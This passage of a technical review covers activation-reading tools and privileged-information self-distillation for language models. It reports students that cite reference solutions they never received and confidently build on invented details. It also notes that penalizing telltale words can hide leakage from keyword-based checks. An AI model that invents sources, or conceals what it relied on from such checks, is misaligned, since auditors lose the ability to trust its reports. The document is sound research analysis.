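The opposite remedy is to give the tool more of the information that the summary's writer had. Bauer and colleagues found that activations from five neighboring layers worked better than activations from one, and that using more positions also helped. When they asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than that of the model itself, which received the same question and the full text.

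In an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the current token's vectors from 28 layers instead of one, plus a single vector that blended the activations of all earlier tokens. The extra layers made it better at detecting concepts the researchers had planted in early layers. The blended vector helped it judge when a piece of prose was written, but made no clear difference to its other test results, including the accuracy of its claims.

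This result counts against the imbalance explanation, but not decisively. A single blended vector can hold only a limited amount of information from a long text. Bazzani and Mossing also trained the blending mechanism during reinforcement learning, so it may have done little to reduce the imbalance during imitation, when the verbalizer was learning which details to include.

A fuller input also led to more copying. When another version received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, the longest passages that its descriptions copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Copied text is faithful, but it doesn't help an auditor who already has the text and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

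### Rewarding accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a direct reward for accuracy. After 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, they added a score from Claude Opus 4.8 to the reward and trained the verbalizer for 50 more steps. Opus compared each description with the text and with four continuations written by the model, then rated the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. The researchers weighted this score to account for about half of the variation in the total reward.

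The short extra phase substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims. The only notable drawback was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to planted concepts. The vagueness score rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

When Bazzani and Mossing used the accuracy reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided false claims by giving few specifics. For the Korean language event, it no longer named Berkeley or Loyola and instead described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

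A vague description of the university may be right if the vector doesn't reveal which one it is. But an accuracy reward doesn't distinguish a verbalizer that lacks a detail from one that has it and leaves it out to avoid being wrong. The descriptions became vague even though Opus was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit. Opus was also instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. The verbalizer can therefore become more accurate about the text without becoming more reliable about the model's inner state.

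### Preferences for the right names and numbers

Zhao and colleagues used one model to read the vector and another to answer questions about it. The first, which they call an inverter, tries to reproduce a text of up to 64 tokens from the vector for the text's last token. The second answers questions using only the reproduced text. The inverter's initial training is as imbalanced as that of any tool in this section, because its target is the entire text.

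They then used direct preference optimization, the method that Banerjee and colleagues had applied to radiology reports. The inverter wrote eight versions of each text, and the researchers scored them with a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × names and numbers

The first two parts measure whether a reader of the version could answer one question about the text's main point and one about a detail. The third measures how well the version's proper nouns and numbers match the original's and penalizes extra ones. Training then favored high-scoring versions over low-scoring ones.

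Four rounds of this training raised the gist score of a 4-billion-parameter inverter reading vectors from Llama 3.1 from 0.346 to 0.625, and its detail score from 0.433 to 0.623. The best question-trained tool scored 0.454 for gist and 0.531 for detail. The training needed the contrast between good and bad versions. In a separate test, imitating only the good versions raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.257, while one round of preference training raised it to 0.334.

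In the same test, the match between names and numbers and the original barely changed. It fell from 0.232 to 0.228, and rose only to 0.242 when the preferences were based solely on names and numbers. This would be expected if the vector gives the inverter little usable information about them, because preferences can teach a model which details to look for but can't supply details it has no way to read.

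The results for patients' names at first seem to tell a happier story.

| Tool | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Three question-trained tools | 1–9% | 87–99% |
| Inverter before preference training | 0% | 6% |
| Inverter after preference training | 3% | 10% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their method produces far fewer invented names. But the names-and-numbers reward can't be the reason, because the rate was already low before preference training and rose slightly during it.

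A likelier explanation is that the question-trained tools had learned to answer everything. On the main test they answered nearly every question, whereas the system with the inverter sometimes declined. If the inverter's text contains no name, the second model can output that no name is given. Patient summaries were also unlike the inverter's training texts, so it may not have learned that they usually begin with a name. On text similar to its training data, it might invent names more often.

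Preference training also made other patient details less accurate. The share of ages correct to within two years fell from 49% to 27%. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model given no information about the patient.

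## Students trained by teachers that see more

In most of the cases so far, the training targets came from a person or model with more information than the learner. The same problem arises in robotics when a learner imitates a demonstrator with privileged information, meaning information the learner lacks. Weihs and colleagues (2021) called the resulting loss the imitation gap. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), they found that the learner averages over whatever it can't observe, which can lead to provably poor behavior.

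Suppose a prize worth 10 points is behind one of two doors. A sign shows which one, but reading it deducts 1 point. A demonstrator who already knows the answer goes straight to the right door and scores 10. A learner that doesn't know the answer and imitates the demonstrator perfectly opens each door half the time and averages 5 points. It would score 9 by reading the sign first, but no demonstration includes that step because the demonstrator never needed it.

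Opening a door at random is like guessing Marcus Delwood's college. The sign shows a second problem with imitation: the learner never sees how to find out what it doesn't know.

### A model's own words as evidence

Now suppose the player can double the stakes after choosing a door. The demonstrator always doubles them, because it always chooses the door with the prize. In the demonstrations, choosing the left door is therefore perfect evidence that the prize is on the left. A learner that chose left at random will treat its own choice as equally good evidence and double the stakes, even though it is wrong half the time.

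Ortega and colleagues described this kind of error in 2021 and called it an auto-suggestive delusion. In the mixture formula, the probability of each hidden fact z changes with the words already written:

p(z | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ∝ p(z | x) × p(y₁ … yₜ₋₁ | x, z)

This update is correct if the writer of those words knew z. If the model wrote them, they contain no information about z beyond what was already in x. But once the model has written that Delwood played at Ohio State, the formula still raises the probability of that college from 20% to 100%. The model can then confidently add further inventions based on the first, such as that he was a Buckeye and lived in Columbus.

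A model that treats its own earlier guesses as evidence can turn one error into several. Exposure bias can do this too, but treating guesses as evidence would affect even a model that imitated its teacher perfectly. In a text written in one go, this habit mainly keeps the invented details consistent with each other. It does more harm in conversation, where a model asked whether it is sure may count its earlier guess as a reason to say yes.

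The solution is for the learner to treat what happens after its choices as evidence, but not the choices themselves. One way to teach this is to let the learner act first and then have the informed teacher show what to do next. If the learner has written "Ohio State" as a player's college, a teacher who knows the real college provides the target for the following words. Over many players, the learner would find that its guesses are usually wrong.

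### A teacher with the answer key

On-policy self-distillation, which became popular in 2026, trains language models in roughly this way. One model serves as both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is extra information. Robert and Qader describe the original version, designed for math problems:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the problem, the correct solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each position in the answer it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
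3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position toward the teacher's.

Training a student with a teacher that sees more provides a target for every token without needing a larger model, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole answer. In the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used against forgetting, the teacher and student see the same information.

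Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, show that the student can't fully match such a teacher. Let x be the problem, y* the correct solution, P_T the teacher's probabilities for the next token and P_S the student's. The loss at each position is the average of KL(P_T ‖ P_S) over the possible solutions. Let P̄ be the teacher's probabilities averaged over those same solutions. The logarithm inside the loss then splits into two parts:

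log(P_T ÷ P_S) = log(P_T ÷ P̄) + log(P̄ ÷ P_S)

The average of the first part is, by definition, the conditional mutual information between the next token and the solution. The second part does not depend on the solution, so its average is KL(P̄ ‖ P_S). Together they give:

loss = I(y_t; y* | x, y_<t) + KL(P̄ ‖ P_S)

Here y_t is the next token and y_<t is everything the student has written so far. The student can reduce only the second term, by moving toward P̄. The first term is positive whenever the solution affects the teacher's choice of token in a way the student can't predict. For example, if "Yes" and "No" are equally likely as far as the student can tell, and the teacher is always certain of the right one, the best student assigns each a probability of 50% and has a loss of 1 bit.

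Whether this gap exists for math problems depends on what "information" means. A well-posed problem determines its answer, so the answer adds no information in Shannon's sense. Yang and colleagues reply that a problem can have several valid solutions, and that a student unable to derive the solution is still uncertain about it. Their second reason concerns usable information, so that part of the gap should shrink as the student gets better at math.

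### Leakage during training

Yang and colleagues argue that this gap harms the student. On average, the hidden solutions push the student only toward P̄. But each training example pushes it toward one specific solution, and these pushes may not cancel out during training. The student can then learn to associate particular problems with particular solutions, encoding answers that it can't derive. They call this privileged information leakage.

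In their example, the trained model is asked, without being given a reference solution, whether a sample mean is within $1 of the population mean. It assumes that the sample has nine prices because "the reference solution" uses nine values. Later it writes that the reference solution's answer is "No", which contradicts the model's own calculation.

Such leakage became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly, then leveled off near its starting value. It kept falling when the student instead learned from a separate teacher that received the same input as the student.

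Yang and colleagues also tried two narrower targets. Leakage was worst when the student learned only from the teacher's most likely token, and mildest when it learned only about its own most likely token. This suggests that the leakage comes from the informed teacher's preferences.

The formula explains the stalled divergence better than the falling accuracy. Once a student had reached P̄, training would not, on average, push it away. Random variation between examples still could, but the size of the training steps also matters. In the main experiments, self-distillation followed its original settings and used a learning rate ten times higher than reinforcement learning did, so overly large updates may have caused some of the decline in accuracy.

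### Using the teacher only to assign credit

The remedy in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, called RLSD, uses the correctness of an answer to decide whether to reinforce it, and uses the teacher only to decide how much credit each token gets. The student writes eight answers to each problem. An answer has a positive advantage A if it scores better than the group's average, and a negative one if it scores worse. Each token's weight is:

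w_t = (P_T(y_t) ÷ P_S(y_t))^sign(A)

If the informed teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, that token gets more credit in a correct answer and less blame in an incorrect one. The weight is always positive, so the teacher can't turn a penalty into a reward.

The researchers tested the methods on an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, using five sets of reasoning problems with images.

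| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning plus a self-distillation loss | 52.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

The teacher had very little influence in RLSD. The researchers limited each weight to between 0.8 and 1.2 and at first averaged it equally with the ordinary weight of 1, so the teacher could change a token's credit by at most 10%. They then reduced the teacher's share to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps.

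This leaves little room for leakage, but it makes the 2.3-point gain over reinforcement learning surprisingly large, and Yang and colleagues give no margins of error. RLSD and self-distillation also differ in more than how they use the teacher. RLSD's teacher received only the final answer, while the self-distillation teacher received a full solution written by a much larger model.

### Leakage that stays with the teacher

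Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found little sign of leakage in the student. They trained models to plan trips and handle customer service requests with software tools. The privileged information came from a stronger model's successful attempts. It was either the tools the stronger model used and the exact inputs it gave them, the names of the tools alone, or a hint that the model in training wrote from the attempt.

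One of their methods is reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the student close to its informed copy. Their main method, π-Distill, has the informed copy perform the tasks, then trains it, the student or both on the results. The student and the informed copy share weights, so training one also changes the other. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rates on new tasks without the extra information.

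| Training | Travel planning | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, student kept close to informed copy | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| Best version of π-Distill | 44.1% | 31.1% |

To measure leakage, the researchers searched the models' messages for terms such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information". In attempts made with the extra information, these terms became more common during training, whichever form the information took. Penalizing the terms reduced their use somewhat but had no noticeable effect on performance. When the student was tested without the extra information, its use of these terms did not increase meaningfully over 300 training steps.

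The rise during training is not a rise in unsupported content, because a teacher that mentions a hint in its prompt is faithful to its input. The mention is unsupported only when it comes from a student that never received the hint.

Several differences could explain why Yang and colleagues' student leaked and this one did not. Penaloza and colleagues always rewarded success at the task, and their privileged information contained another model's actions rather than its reasoning. Their final experiments also penalized the telltale words, which may have hidden some leakage. A keyword search can't detect a student that uses a memorized answer without mentioning it. Still, the gains on new tasks show that the student learned more than the answers to its training tasks.

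### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves with a simple task that an information gap doesn't have to produce leakage. A model has to write a string of 0s and 1s in which all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average.

The teacher receives the student's finished string as privileged information and outputs that string's last digit at every position. This rule always succeeds when the teacher writes a string itself. But the student doesn't have access to its last digit while writing the earlier ones. Given only what the student has written so far, the teacher's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every position, which is how the student already behaves. Exact distillation therefore leaves the student unchanged.

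The information gap here is 1 bit per token, the maximum for a choice between two digits, yet the student learns no false associations. This result holds for the average over all possible strings, so it doesn't rule out leakage when a model trains repeatedly on a limited set of solutions.

Training the student on strings written by the teacher would work perfectly. Those strings are all 0s or all 1s, so the student would learn to pick the first digit at random and repeat it. This treats the student's own first choice as evidence about the remaining digits, which is harmless here because either digit is acceptable. The same approach leads to errors in the Delwood case because only one college is correct.

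Feng and colleagues also show that distillation from a better-informed teacher passes on the teacher's average change in probabilities, which helps if it favors tokens that improve the student's own chances of success. They designed their method, also called PAST, to produce such changes. It gives the teacher the student's complete attempt and trains the teacher to correct failed attempts while staying close to the student's way of writing.

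On three sets of competition math problems, the method raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 38.6% to 48.4%, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 42.8%. Showing the teacher the student's attempt without training the teacher added only 0.6 points to the result of ordinary self-distillation, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. After 100 updates, ordinary self-distillation was still about four points better than no training, so the early peak and decline that Yang and colleagues found are not inevitable.

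### When extra information helps

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from its own input. They cite a driving system in which the teacher received an exact map of the scene and the student had only a camera. The student could learn from the teacher because the image showed the same cars and roads.

Language models seem to learn more from a teacher that has seen hints about how to solve a problem than from one that has seen the answer. Robert and Qader report results from *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. Accuracy on a Chinese exam benchmark was 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5% when it had the final answer, and 71.3% when it had hints for each step without the calculations. A student can learn to come up with such steps for new problems, which the answer to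 a single problem doesn't help it solve.

Giving the teacher full solutions can be especially harmful when training models that reason at length before answering. In one experiment that Robert and Qader cite, this lowered such models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, although the same information helped models trained to follow instructions. A teacher that has the answer gives low probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a check or a new approach. The student then learns to check its work less, although it needs to check more than the teacher does.

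Yu and colleagues try to separate what a student can learn from what it could only know with the extra information. They give the information to both the teacher and the student and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. Any remaining difference should reflect the teacher's greater ability. When they trained without the 20% of tokens where this difference was largest, the student improved only about half as much as usual by step 100. Excluding a random 20% had little effect.

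Giving both models the information and training on every token worked worse than giving it to neither. Giving it to only one improved results at first, but they later declined. The method instead uses the comparison to choose how strongly the student should follow the teacher on each token.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, reduce the teacher's influence wherever its probabilities differ greatly from the student's. The target for the next token is proportional to:

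P_T^(1−α) × P_S^α

The value of α increases with the disagreement between the teacher and student. On science questions, this raised accuracy by up to 4.2% over the comparison methods. It also kept the student's choices more varied than ordinary self-distillation did. However, large disagreements can occur where the student has the most to learn. Disagreement alone can't show whether the teacher is using a skill the student could acquire or an answer it could only memorize.

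### How much leakage is unsupported content?

The word "leakage" covers several problems, only some of which involve unsupported content. A student that cites a reference solution it never received is inventing a source. The mixture argument explains this error well, because the teacher's words depend on a document missing from the student's input. The error resembles the made-up dates in the summaries of Cochrane reviews.

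A memorized answer to a math problem is harder to classify. It follows from the problem, so it is faithful by the usual definition even if the student can't derive it. The danger is that the student will guess the answer to a new problem with the same confidence. The loss of words like "wait" is a different case because it adds no claim to the text, though it can leave more wrong claims uncorrected.

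Keyword searches can find a student's invented references to privileged information, but not guesses made without such references. To detect these guesses, researchers could remove a necessary number from training problems and count how often the student still gives a definite answer. If that count rose during self-distillation but not during reinforcement learning on the same problems, it would show that the better-informed teacher had taught the student to answer without the information it needed.
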